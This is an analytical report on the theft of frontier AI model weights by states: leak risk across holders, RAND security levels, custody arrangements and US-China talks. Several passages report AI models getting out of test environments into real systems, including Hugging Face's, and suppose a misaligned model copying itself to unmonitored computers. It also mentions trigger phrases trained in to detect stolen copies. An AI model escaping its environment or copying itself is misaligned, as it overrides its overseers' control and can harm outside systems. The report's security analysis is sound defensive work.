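Anyone with an ordinary computer could use EternalBlue, but running a frontier model takes expensive hardware. Holding the 3.6-terabyte example in memory would take at least 45 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 12 if the model were compressed fourfold, as some companies do to serve customers. A new holder would also need engineers who could split the model across the chips and write or adapt the software to run it. Most of the people who downloaded the NSA's tools couldn't meet these requirements, so a second loss of weights would do less immediate harm than a loss of exploits on the same scale. The requirements wouldn't stop a gang that could rent the hardware or sell the file to somebody who had it.

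Exploits lose most of their value when people install the patch, whereas models lose theirs when better ones become freely available. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, developers could match a model that cost $64 million in computing to train for about $1 million four years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

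Free models that nearly match the best ones are already common. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese AI, lists "near-frontier performance" among the reasons that American companies use Chinese open-weight models. It also finds that much of this apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a stolen model can stop being exceptional partly because other companies have used the answers of its successors to copy their capabilities.

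As Nevo argued, a dangerous model stays dangerous after better ones appear, at least until defences improve. But losing the stolen copy adds little danger once anyone can download an equally dangerous model, so a second loss does most of its harm before then. The exception is a stolen model with a dangerous skill that the makers of free models have deliberately left out of theirs.

A state may also be more likely to lose control of a model as the model ages, because it might guard an old model less carefully or might publish one that had lost much of its value, as the Shadow Brokers did with EternalBlue.

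### Know-how that leaks without a file

Training methods and other design knowledge are harder to keep secret than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights" and studied how developers could protect it, with the help of 20 experts in AI and security. They identified 44 ways it could leak. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are also in documents, on laptops and in employees' heads. Some of the most important ideas take only a few sentences to explain, so they have what the researchers call no "size defense". Participants said they could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

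Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once. A stolen training method does not, but a thief with enough chips, data and skilled staff can use it to improve several generations of its own models. The researchers give the example of a thief who learned how to train models from human feedback before anyone published the technique, and who could have used it in every language model it trained afterwards.

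A state would probably find stolen methods harder to keep to itself than stolen weights. To benefit from the methods, it has to teach them to its engineers, who may later change jobs or talk to colleagues elsewhere. A criminal gang could do little with most of these methods, so their spread mainly helps other states and companies that can already train large models. But cheap techniques for improving a finished model might let a small group get more out of one it had downloaded.

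### The public record of stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it mentions other break-ins at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems.

The closest known case since then involves Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses and was breached twice in October 2026. In the first breach, hackers used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, says that in some cases they reached datasets and "partially created" AI models. On 24 October, somebody broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's servers and got access to tens of thousands of files.

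Accounts of what the hackers took differ. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, which relays TechCrunch, lists chat transcripts, payment information and some datasets, but no weights. On 10 November, Cedar News' *Fireworks AI breidt bekendmaking over datalek uit met datasets en modelgewichten* (2026) reported that the company had widened its disclosure to include datasets and model weights. If that is right, this is a publicly known theft of some kind of model weights. Fireworks gives its customers access to open models, so the weights may have been customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download. There is no public evidence that the hackers got a frontier developer's closed model. The company believes the hackers wanted money and may have planned to resell access to language models.

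Around the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile groups to access their weights, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Khanna thought theft by China could wipe out the American lead, but that theft by a hostile group outside any government could endanger everyone. If China stole weights and then lost them to such a group, the first problem could become the second. Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. This was his own estimate, not a report of a known theft.

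The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model. Outsiders discovered the Chinese copy of the NSA's EpMe exploit only because it was used in an attack, and a thief who ran a stolen model on a private server would leave no copy for outsiders to find.

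## Would a state that stole weights guard them better than their developer?

A state that stole a frontier model's weights would have to protect its copy from others who wanted it. The theft alone wouldn't show that the state could do this better than the developer, because the developer's security would have failed against one attacker, probably one of the best in the world. The same security may keep criminal gangs out for years.

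### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study divides attacks into five classes by the skill and money behind them, and for each class describes a security level (SL) that could probably stop it. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls, a second proof of identity at login |
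| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
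| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

SL4 and SL5 are partly aimed at the same states, but at different amounts of effort. SL4 should stop operations that the leading states can mount more than 100 times a year. SL5 is needed against operations that they reserve for a handful of targets. Such an operation might have the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

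RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from government, security companies and AI developers. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

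### What developers claim in 2026

The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that no developers publicly state where they stand on this scale. The speaker added that some weights were still stored on researchers' own laptops, which would not meet even SL2.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the protections it calls ASL-3, which is its own label and not a RAND level. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic thinks a developer would probably need security roughly in line with SL4 on RAND's scale if its model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, or automate the work of large research teams.

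Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's reasoning: some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise Anthropic might fall behind. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had begun "moonshot" research projects on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests that it cannot yet stop them.

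OpenAI has tightened its security because of Astra, the first model it has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of weights among the company's new requirements. The list does not show which attackers these measures would stop.

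No one seems to have reached SL5 yet. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* was only at its first revision in 2026, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there. It is therefore reasonable to assume that no developer can reliably stop a top-priority operation by a leading state.

A theft by such a state would mostly confirm what people already suspected about the developer. If a middling intelligence service took the weights in a routine operation, the developer was probably below SL4 as well, and several other states might already have the same model. The thief's carelessness would then do little to spread the model to more states, but it would still matter a great deal to criminals who could not have broken into the developer.

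For a state that doesn't yet have the model, the thief's copy matters most when it is easier to steal than the developer's. That could happen soon after the developer discovers the theft. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks developers might respond with much heavier security, so that a thief gets only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if thieves got many. If developers do respond that way, other states might have a better chance of stealing the model from the thief.

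### Why a state might do better

A state gains most from a stolen model while its rivals don't have it. Banerjee thinks there is decent value in stealing a model that the developer uses internally and has not released. He imagines a model that makes AI research five times as fast, which a lagging country could run to overtake the leaders. The country would lose much of that lead if another competitor got the weights.

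Selling the weights would undermine the same advantage. Banerjee suggests another country might pay more than $100 million, but he assumes the only buyers would be countries racing to build the most advanced AI. He also doubts that stolen weights are worth much if freely available models are only a couple of months behind.

A state that stole an American frontier model would also face diplomatic consequences if the theft became known. Banerjee describes how a developer could prove the theft by training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then entering the phrase into any service it suspects of running a stolen copy. The test works only if the developer can send the model a message, so a state that wants to deny the theft has a reason to keep outsiders from using the model, let alone copying it.

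States already have much of what developers would need to build. SL5 requires protection equivalent to that for the most tightly controlled American secrets, and several governments have decades of experience with classified networks, guarded buildings and background checks. *AI Security Priorities* calls on governments to share classified warnings with AI companies, adapt their vetting of personnel and pay for security that companies can't justify commercially. Some of its authors work for businesses that sell AI security services and could profit from its advice. A state thief with a large intelligence service would already have most of what the paper recommends.

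A state can also demand more of its staff than a company can. RAND recommends occasionally testing employees' integrity at SL4, and supervising everyone who enters the place where the weights are kept at SL5. Measures at these levels that would hurt productivity and workplace culture were among the most controversial with RAND's experts. An intelligence service can impose them more easily, and it can also forbid foreign travel and threaten prison. Harsh treatment might deter some employees from stealing, but it might also provoke others to steal. Joshua Schulte took the CIA's archive after a workplace dispute.

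A state's biggest advantage may be that it needn't serve the public. OpenAI has pointed out that weights must be decrypted and deployed before anyone can use them. In its view, the need to keep them available online makes them harder to protect than other valuable software. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a sealed data centre with limited connections, fixed software and devices that let data pass in only one direction. A spy agency might need the model for only a few hundred analysts, so it could accept those limits. A company that updates its products every few weeks would find that much harder.

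Weights also suit this kind of protection, because a state could put all of its stolen weights in one building, which it couldn't do with training methods.

A capable state could protect stolen weights well, but it might not. The CIA had a classified network, vetted staff and good reasons for secrecy, but it ran the network carelessly and lost its hacking tools. RAND cites US intelligence agencies as examples of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

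### Why use would weaken the protection

A state that stole a model would have to run it to benefit from it. Intelligence analysts, military planners, weapons laboratories and state hackers could all argue for access. Some of them work on networks deliberately isolated from one another, so giving all of them the model might require several copies.

Speeding up AI research, which Banerjee considers the most valuable use, could require some of the widest sharing. A state would have to give the model to its best AI researchers, many of whom probably work for companies. Those companies would want to study the model, adapt it and run it alongside their own. Each might set up another copy, and RAND warns that one less secure copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive protection.

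However, more users don't necessarily require more copies. At SL3 and above, people send requests to the model through restricted software and cannot read the weights, so thousands of analysts could share one copy. The number of people who can read the weights matters much more. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of 50 employees with full access, each of whom the company is 98 percent sure would not steal. The chance that none of them steals is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent. With only five such employees, it would be about 90 percent. These figures are correct only if the employees' decisions are independent, which is doubtful if a foreign service is trying to bribe all of them.

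The theft would also give other intelligence services new reasons to break into the state's systems. The victim's intelligence services would want to know who had the model and what they were doing with it, and might try to destroy the copy. They would have little need to take the weights, since the developer still has them, but their break-in could leave an opening for someone else. Rival services might want the weights for themselves, just as Turla took an Iranian group's implants.

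This danger is smaller while the theft is secret. Rivals know which companies have the best models, but they are unlikely to plan a break-in for weights they don't know a state has. Secrecy gives the state some protection, at least until the developer notices the theft, a spy reports it, or the state uses the model in a way that reveals it.

The state would also have to run the model on much the same hardware and software as everyone else. Nevo called machine learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure". He said that few people audit the chips' built-in software, and that some widely used programs come with a warning that they are not meant for secure environments. Isolation would make these flaws harder to reach, but people carry devices into isolated buildings. According to Nevo, staff at several American nuclear sites have plugged in USB sticks that attackers left for them to find.

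The model itself could cause a leak. Banerjee lists the possibility that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those of its makers, copies itself to computers that nobody is monitoring. Nobody has shown that a model has escaped from a thief in this way, but developers have misjudged what their models could reach:

- In July 2026, OpenAI models with reduced safeguards got out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated. They found an unknown flaw and reached the working systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*.
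- Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its models got into real computer systems. They were running without cyber safeguards for a test, and a configuration error had given them internet access.

Woodward and Rogoyski blame OpenAI's incident on poor isolation and the decision to switch off safeguards, and reject the idea that the models "went rogue". A state that stole a model could make the same mistakes. If it removed the safeguards, it would be running the model with less knowledge of its behaviour than the developer had.

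### Attackers with AI help

Attackers in 2026 can use AI to do work that once needed a skilled team. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a test that the British and American government AI institutes published on 23 July. The testers ran several models against a simulated company network. The full attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got to step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven attempts in ten. The difference was larger in a test of writing exploits for 41 recent flaws in a web browser component. The best closed models used about 20 of the flaws to run code of their choice, while Kimi K3 did this with none.

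The network was weakly defended, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from them. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found in March 2026 that AI-run attacks tend to be fairly easy to detect. They conclude that AI makes it easier to exploit existing weaknesses but does not yet get attackers into well-maintained systems. Anthropic (2026) goes further and argues, based on cases of misuse it caught, that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed hackers and individuals.

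These tools matter most when a stolen model is kept somewhere poorly run, such as a contractor's office with old passwords and unpatched machines. A few years ago, a criminal gang might have lacked the skill to move through that network. It would need less skill now, but it would still have to know the weights were there or find them by luck. A completely isolated site is very different from the target in the test.

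The developer faces the same attackers as the state and has newer models to help with defence. The state could use its stolen model to look for flaws in its own network, and a model as capable as Astra would help a great deal. But attackers would eventually have better models, so the state would need a steady supply of newer ones.

### Three patterns of custody

How well a state protected the weights would depend largely on where it put them. It might keep one copy at a sealed site, share copies among agencies and national companies, or give them to contractors. Some known losses of hacking tools, and one apparent success, give a rough idea of what to expect.

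| Pattern | Likeliest route out | Case it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| One sealed site | An administrator, or an infected device that somebody carries in | The CIA's "Gold folder", which WikiLeaks probably never got |
| Shared use by agencies and companies | The least careful place with a copy | The NSA's hacking tools, which teams in several American states used |
| Contractor access | A sale, or a hoard that the state doesn't know about | Peter Williams, who sold exploits, and Harold Martin, who took files home |

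In a sealed site, the main danger would come from the few people who run the machines. The Gold folder is an encouraging example, but Schulte used administrator privileges to steal other archives from the same network, so a sealed site's security depends on how well the state supervises its administrators. Sealing the site would also limit what the state could do with the model. Scientists could work inside the building, but state hackers would find it awkward to direct live attacks from a network with no ordinary internet connection.

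Governments already hold frontier models lawfully. For example, in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). The lab planned to move the machine to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

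Seven months later, on 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 for national security research. NNSA (2025), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, confirmed that the machine had moved to a classified network. The plan was to open it to three laboratories from the beginning. A state with a stolen model would probably also face requests to use it from several institutions within months.

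The laboratories share one machine, which is much safer than giving each laboratory its own. If researchers can only send the model questions, the risk depends mainly on the people who administer Venado. If they can also copy its files, the risk depends on everyone with an account. OpenAI and Microsoft helped to install the model at Los Alamos. A state that stole the weights would have to rely on its own engineers, and more of them might need direct access to the weights.

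A state is also likely to share the weights more widely over time. It might begin with one machine for three laboratories and later give the army or a favoured company its own copy. By early 2025, the American national laboratories were already using OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications. The NSA also loosened its storage rules because its safes had become too heavy for the building.

Contractors would be the hardest to supervise. Williams stole from his employer for more than three years, and the NSA learned of Martin's hoard only from an outsider. A state that gave stolen weights to contractors would depend on their security as well as its own, and it might not be able to complain openly if they lost a model it denied having.

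Even a developer that doesn't share its weights can have contractors who misuse its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that Anthropic learned about from an outside tip in April 2026. A few people at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. They could access Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks.

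Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and nobody took any weights. It could contain the problem that quickly because the contractors had only been sending requests to models on Anthropic's systems. If they had held a copy of the model, cancelling the key would not have recovered the copy.

### A conditional answer

A state with strong security services would probably guard a stolen model better than its developer does if it kept one copy at a sealed site and let very few people touch the weights. Criminals would have little chance of getting in. Other leading states would find the weights harder to steal than from a company that serves the public, but the CIA's experience suggests that they could still succeed, or that an insider could take the weights out. Shared use of a single machine could be nearly as safe if users could not copy the model.

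The answer changes if the state hands out copies. Developers also spread their weights over many machines, so a state with copies at several well-run agencies might protect them about as well as a developer does. If it gave copies to companies and contractors with weaker security, it would probably protect them less well than the developer. A state that is good at stealing may also be bad at protecting what it has. OilRig, an Iranian hacking group, broke into organisations in 27 countries but lost its own tools.

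The state's choice between these arrangements would probably change over time. At first, it would have reason to keep the model at a sealed site, to protect its lead and hide the theft. Later, more of its agencies would want the model, the lead would shrink as better models appeared, and the theft might become public anyway. A stolen model is therefore probably safest in the first months, when it is also most valuable, and more likely to leak as the state uses it more widely.

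## Why each added holder raises the chance of a leak

When a state steals a model's weights, the developer still has its own copy, so the weights can leak from two places instead of one. The theft can therefore make a leak more likely even if the state guards its copy better than the developer does.

### The arithmetic of a second copy

Suppose a model has n holders, and let p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ be the chance that each of them loses a working copy to an outsider in a given year. A holder with a leak probability of p keeps its copy safe with probability 1 − p. If the losses are independent, meaning that one holder's loss makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance that every copy stays safe is the product of these numbers. In all other cases at least one copy leaks, so the chance of a leak is

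$$P = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)\cdots(1 - p_n)$$

The real probabilities are unknown, so these numbers are assumptions. Suppose the developer has a 10 percent chance of a leak each year and a careful state that stole the weights has a 3 percent chance. The chance that both copies stay safe for the year is 0.90 × 0.97, or 87.3 percent, so the chance of a leak is 12.7 percent, compared with 10 percent without the theft. The extra 2.7 points come from cases in which the state loses its copy and the developer doesn't. Any state that could lose its copy therefore adds some risk.

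If the state then gives copies to four contractors, each with a leak probability of 10 percent, the total rises much further.

| Holders | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (10%) | 10.0% | 41.0% |
| Developer and state (3%) | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| Developer, state and four contractors (10% each) | 42.7% | 93.8% |

The 3 percent figure for the state's yearly risk could easily be wrong. The known losses of hacking tools fit a yearly risk from under 1 percent to 25 percent, depending on how many states hold such tools and how many losses stay secret. The chance of a leak from the state or the developer within a year would be 10.9 percent if the state's risk were 1 percent, and 32.5 percent if it were 25 percent.

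The same formula applies to the people inside a single holder. Nevo gives the example of a company that is 98 percent sure it can trust each of 50 employees. He told Rodriguez and Harris that no chief executive has 50 employees who deserve that much trust, because the weights are worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars and outsiders might bribe or blackmail staff or appeal to their beliefs.

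If 50 people could read the state's copy, each would need a 99.94 percent chance of not leaking it during the year to keep the overall risk at 3 percent. If only five could read it, 99.4 percent would be enough. Both figures assume that nobody breaks in from outside.

### One weak link or many small risks?

Economists have a simpler model, in which the least careful member of a group determines how safe everyone is. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, called this the weakest-link rule and contrasted it with the usual assumption that contributions to a shared good add up. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the rule to computer security, comparing it to a city wall of uneven height, where the lowest point determines whether the defence succeeds.

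The rule suits a single attacker who knows where all the copies are and has one attempt. That attacker would target a holder with a 10 percent leak probability and ignore the state at 3 percent, so the state's copy would add no risk. The four contractors would not add any either, because none of them is weaker than the developer.

But holders can also lose a copy for unconnected reasons. The CIA lost its tools to a resentful programmer, Trenchant to a manager who wanted money, and an Iranian group to Russian spies. None of these thieves seems to have been comparing holders to find the weakest. When losses are unconnected, many small risks can add up to more than one large one. If each of twenty holders has a 1 percent chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 18.2 percent, nearly twice that of a lone developer with a 10 percent chance.

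The weakest-link rule is still a good guide to where extra security reduces risk most. Halving the developer's leak probability would cut the combined risk from 12.7 percent to just under 8 percent, while halving the state's would cut it only to a little over 11 percent.

Varian also found that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as it gains members, provided that some find it harder than others to take care, because each new member might be less careful than the rest. If one in five organisations were careless, a single holder would have a 20 percent chance of being careless, but a group of five would have a 67 percent chance of including at least one careless holder. Adding identical members doesn't change reliability in Varian's model, but it still raises the risk in the leak formula, because even equally careful holders can have separate accidents.

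### Why guard a copy that someone else may lose?

Other holders also affect how much it is worth spending on security. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) studied this using airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. In the model, an airline can screen the bags that its own passengers check in, but has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines.

Let p be the chance that an airline without screening loses a plane to a bag it checked in itself, q the chance that a dangerous bag arrives from another airline, L the loss from an explosion and c the cost of screening. An airline on its own should screen its bags if c is less than pL, the loss it expects to avoid. If the other airline doesn't screen, the first should screen only if c is less than p(1 − q)L, because its screening doesn't help when a bag from the other airline destroys the plane anyway.

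In the paper's example, L is 1,000, p is 0.2, q is 0.1 and screening costs 185. Screening is worth 200 to an airline if the other airline also screens, but only 180 if it doesn't. Each airline therefore wants to do whatever the other does, so they could end up with neither screening, even though they would be better off if both did.

A state with stolen weights is in a similar position if it wants only itself and the developer to have them. Suppose this exclusivity is worth $1 billion to the state. Eliminating its own 3 percent risk of leaking the model would be worth $30 million a year if no one else could leak it. If the developer had a 10 percent risk, the value would fall to $27 million. Adding the four contractors would lower it to about $18 million, and with 20 other holders at 10 percent each, it would be less than $4 million.

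The drop is steeper than it would be for airlines, because a transferred bag can reach only one airline, whereas every holder has the whole model. Kunreuther and Heal thought computer networks were closer to this case, since one infected machine can compromise all the others. In such a network, the incentive to protect any single machine falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

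A state would have reasons to protect its copy even then. A leak from its own servers, unlike one from the developer's, might expose the theft. The state also decides how many contractors get copies, a kind of control that an airline lacks. The airline model is therefore most useful as a warning about what happens after the copies have spread. A ministry may see little point in paying for a sealed building if it knows that the army and three companies also have the weights.

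### Holders with the same weaknesses

The leak formula assumes that losses are independent, but in practice they wouldn't be. However the losses are related, the chance of at least one leak can't be lower than the highest individual probability or higher than the sum of the holders' probabilities. For the developer and the state, this gives a range of 10 to 13 percent, so the assumption hardly matters, and the formula's 12.7 percent is near the top. With the four contractors included, the range is 10 to 53 percent, so the 42.7 percent in the table depends heavily on the assumption.

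Holders of the same model would probably share some weaknesses, because they would run it on similar chips and software. An attacker who found a flaw in that software could use it against several of them. In the SolarWinds operation, one corrupted update reached many organisations. Nevo described to Rodriguez and Harris two ways an attacker could collect such flaws. China requires researchers and organisations with a presence there to report flaws they find to the government, which he said passes them to its hackers. A skilled group could also break into the channels researchers use to report flaws to vendors, and see new ones as they came in.

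Shared weaknesses make leaks cluster. If each holder's chance of a leak stays the same, more years would pass with no leak than the formula predicts, but a year with a leak would be more likely to have several. One leak to a criminal gang may do as much harm as three leaks to the same gang, but three leaks to different groups would do more.

Some holders are persistently careless and others persistently careful, and outsiders don't know which is which. The five-year figures ignore this because they treat each year's risk as independent. Suppose the developer's annual leak probability is equally likely to be 2 percent or 18 percent. The average is still 10 percent, but the chance of a leak over five years is 36.3 percent rather than 41.0 percent, because a developer that gets through the first years without a leak is more likely to be a careful one. A developer that has just suffered a theft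 is more likely to be a careless one, unless it has since improved its security.

### Leaks that create new holders

The calculation so far uses a fixed number of holders, but every leak adds at least one, and the new holder may well be less careful than the one that lost the copy. If the state's model reached a criminal gang that had a 50 percent chance of losing or selling it within a year, the yearly chance of another leak would rise from 12.7 percent to about 56 percent. The Coruna kit passed through three groups in less than a year, which makes a chance that high believable for exploits but doesn't show how fast weights would spread.

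This kind of spread speeds up over time. If every holder had a 10 percent chance each year of producing one more holder, the average number of holders would double in about seven years. At 50 percent, it would double in less than two years. This calculation probably exaggerates the spread of a frontier model, because many would-be holders couldn't run it, and a gang that had paid for a copy would want to keep competitors from getting one.

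A public dump ends the process at once, because anyone with suitable hardware can then become a holder. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) extended their earlier work to events that can happen only once. A dump is close to such an event, because nobody gains much by stealing another copy afterward. The formula covers both dumps and quiet thefts by other intelligence services, so the 12.7 percent is the yearly chance that somebody new gets the weights. The chance that the public gets them must be lower.

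### Four months or five years

The danger of a leak matters only until other people get an equally good model without stealing it. Suppose freely available models catch up with the stolen one after four months. If the yearly risk of 12.7 percent is spread evenly over the year, the chance of a leak in those four months is about 4.4 percent. It would be 3.5 percent if only the developer held a copy, so the state's copy adds about one percentage point. If the four contractors also held copies, the chance would be 17 percent.

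The four-month lag is an assumption, and the real lag depends on what the model is used for. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* described China, whose companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, as "slightly behind" the United States at the cutting edge. The gap looked much larger in the British and American hacking tests that July, when the best closed models far outdid the open-weight Kimi K3 at writing browser exploits. A one-year lag would raise the chance of a leak during the exclusive period to 12.7 percent, and a two-year lag to 23.8 percent.

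The period would also be longer if the state stole a model that the developer had not yet released. Makers of free models would then have to match a model they might not know existed, and they couldn't train their own models on its answers.

When rivals are only months behind, a state has less to lose from a leak because its advantage would soon disappear anyway. This short lag does much less to limit the danger to everyone else, which lasts until defences improve. Fixing software flaws might take months, but preparing for a new biological weapon could take many years. Over five years, the assumed risk of a leak from the developer or the state is 49.3 percent, compared with 4.4 percent over the short lag.

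### Slowing the spread after a first theft

The developer's government can't control how many copies a thief keeps, but it can limit the number of lawful copies. Instead of giving every agency and contractor its own copy, it can have them share a machine from which they can't copy the weights. The developer can also tighten its own security, which still reduces the risk of a leak after a theft. If a theft led the developer to halve its leak probability from 10 to 5 percent, the combined risk would be just under 8 percent, lower than the 10 percent risk before the state had a copy.

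Defenders also need a warning before the model reaches weaker attackers. The NSA's tip gave Microsoft time to issue a patch before the 2017 dump. A developer whose model had been stolen could use its own copy to find flaws and report them to vendors without disclosing the theft. If the theft were made public, other intelligence services would learn that there was a second copy to steal. It would be much harder to prepare hospitals and vaccine makers for a biological threat without explaining why.

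Governments could plan such warnings in advance. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how well the US government could respond to several kinds of AI emergency, including a foreign theft of weights. They recommended:

- a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI-related threat to national security;
- a dedicated emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities and coordinate departments;
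- written plans for particular scenarios, with triggers agreed in advance;
- regular drills to find out whether the plans work.

None of these protections would recover a leaked or stolen copy. Wasil and colleagues warned that a leak or theft of weights could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond, and they wanted the protections in place before developers built sufficiently capable models.

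New holders also need hardware to run the weights. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The rules are meant to hold back Chinese AI, but similar checks on who rents large numbers of chips might delay a gang that had the weights but no chips of its own. Such checks would do little against a holder with its own data centre.

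### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

Rival states have a common interest in keeping powerful models away from everyone else, even when one of them has stolen from the other. In May 2026, after President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on good practice to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between the two governments. The news site Semafor found American politicians divided over the idea, but not along party lines. Some thought it could backfire, and even supporters were wary of trusting China.

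By the autumn, the talks had turned to accidents and misunderstandings. On 20 September, Bessent said the United States had proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how this would work. Trump and Xi agreed on an alert system at the White House later that month. The administration, which prefers the term "super intelligence", said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

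On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, in Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

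In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting focused on an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. In that interview he did not repeat the aim of keeping models from non-state groups, and he said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American developers to stay ahead.

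The airline example suggests one reason to revive the May aim. Each side's spending on security is worth more if the other side also protects its models, so a believable promise from one could persuade the other to do more. But Chinese companies publish the weights of models such as Kimi K3, and non-state groups can download them. An agreement to keep weights from such groups would have to cover those releases or apply only to unpublished models.

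Stolen weights would be the hardest case for the alert channel. A state that lost its stolen copy to a criminal gang would be the first to know and could give the most useful warning, but doing so would mean admitting the original theft. China calls the American accusations of distillation "groundless", and it would have far more to deny if it had stolen the weights. It might still warn that a gang had a dangerous model without saying where the gang got it.
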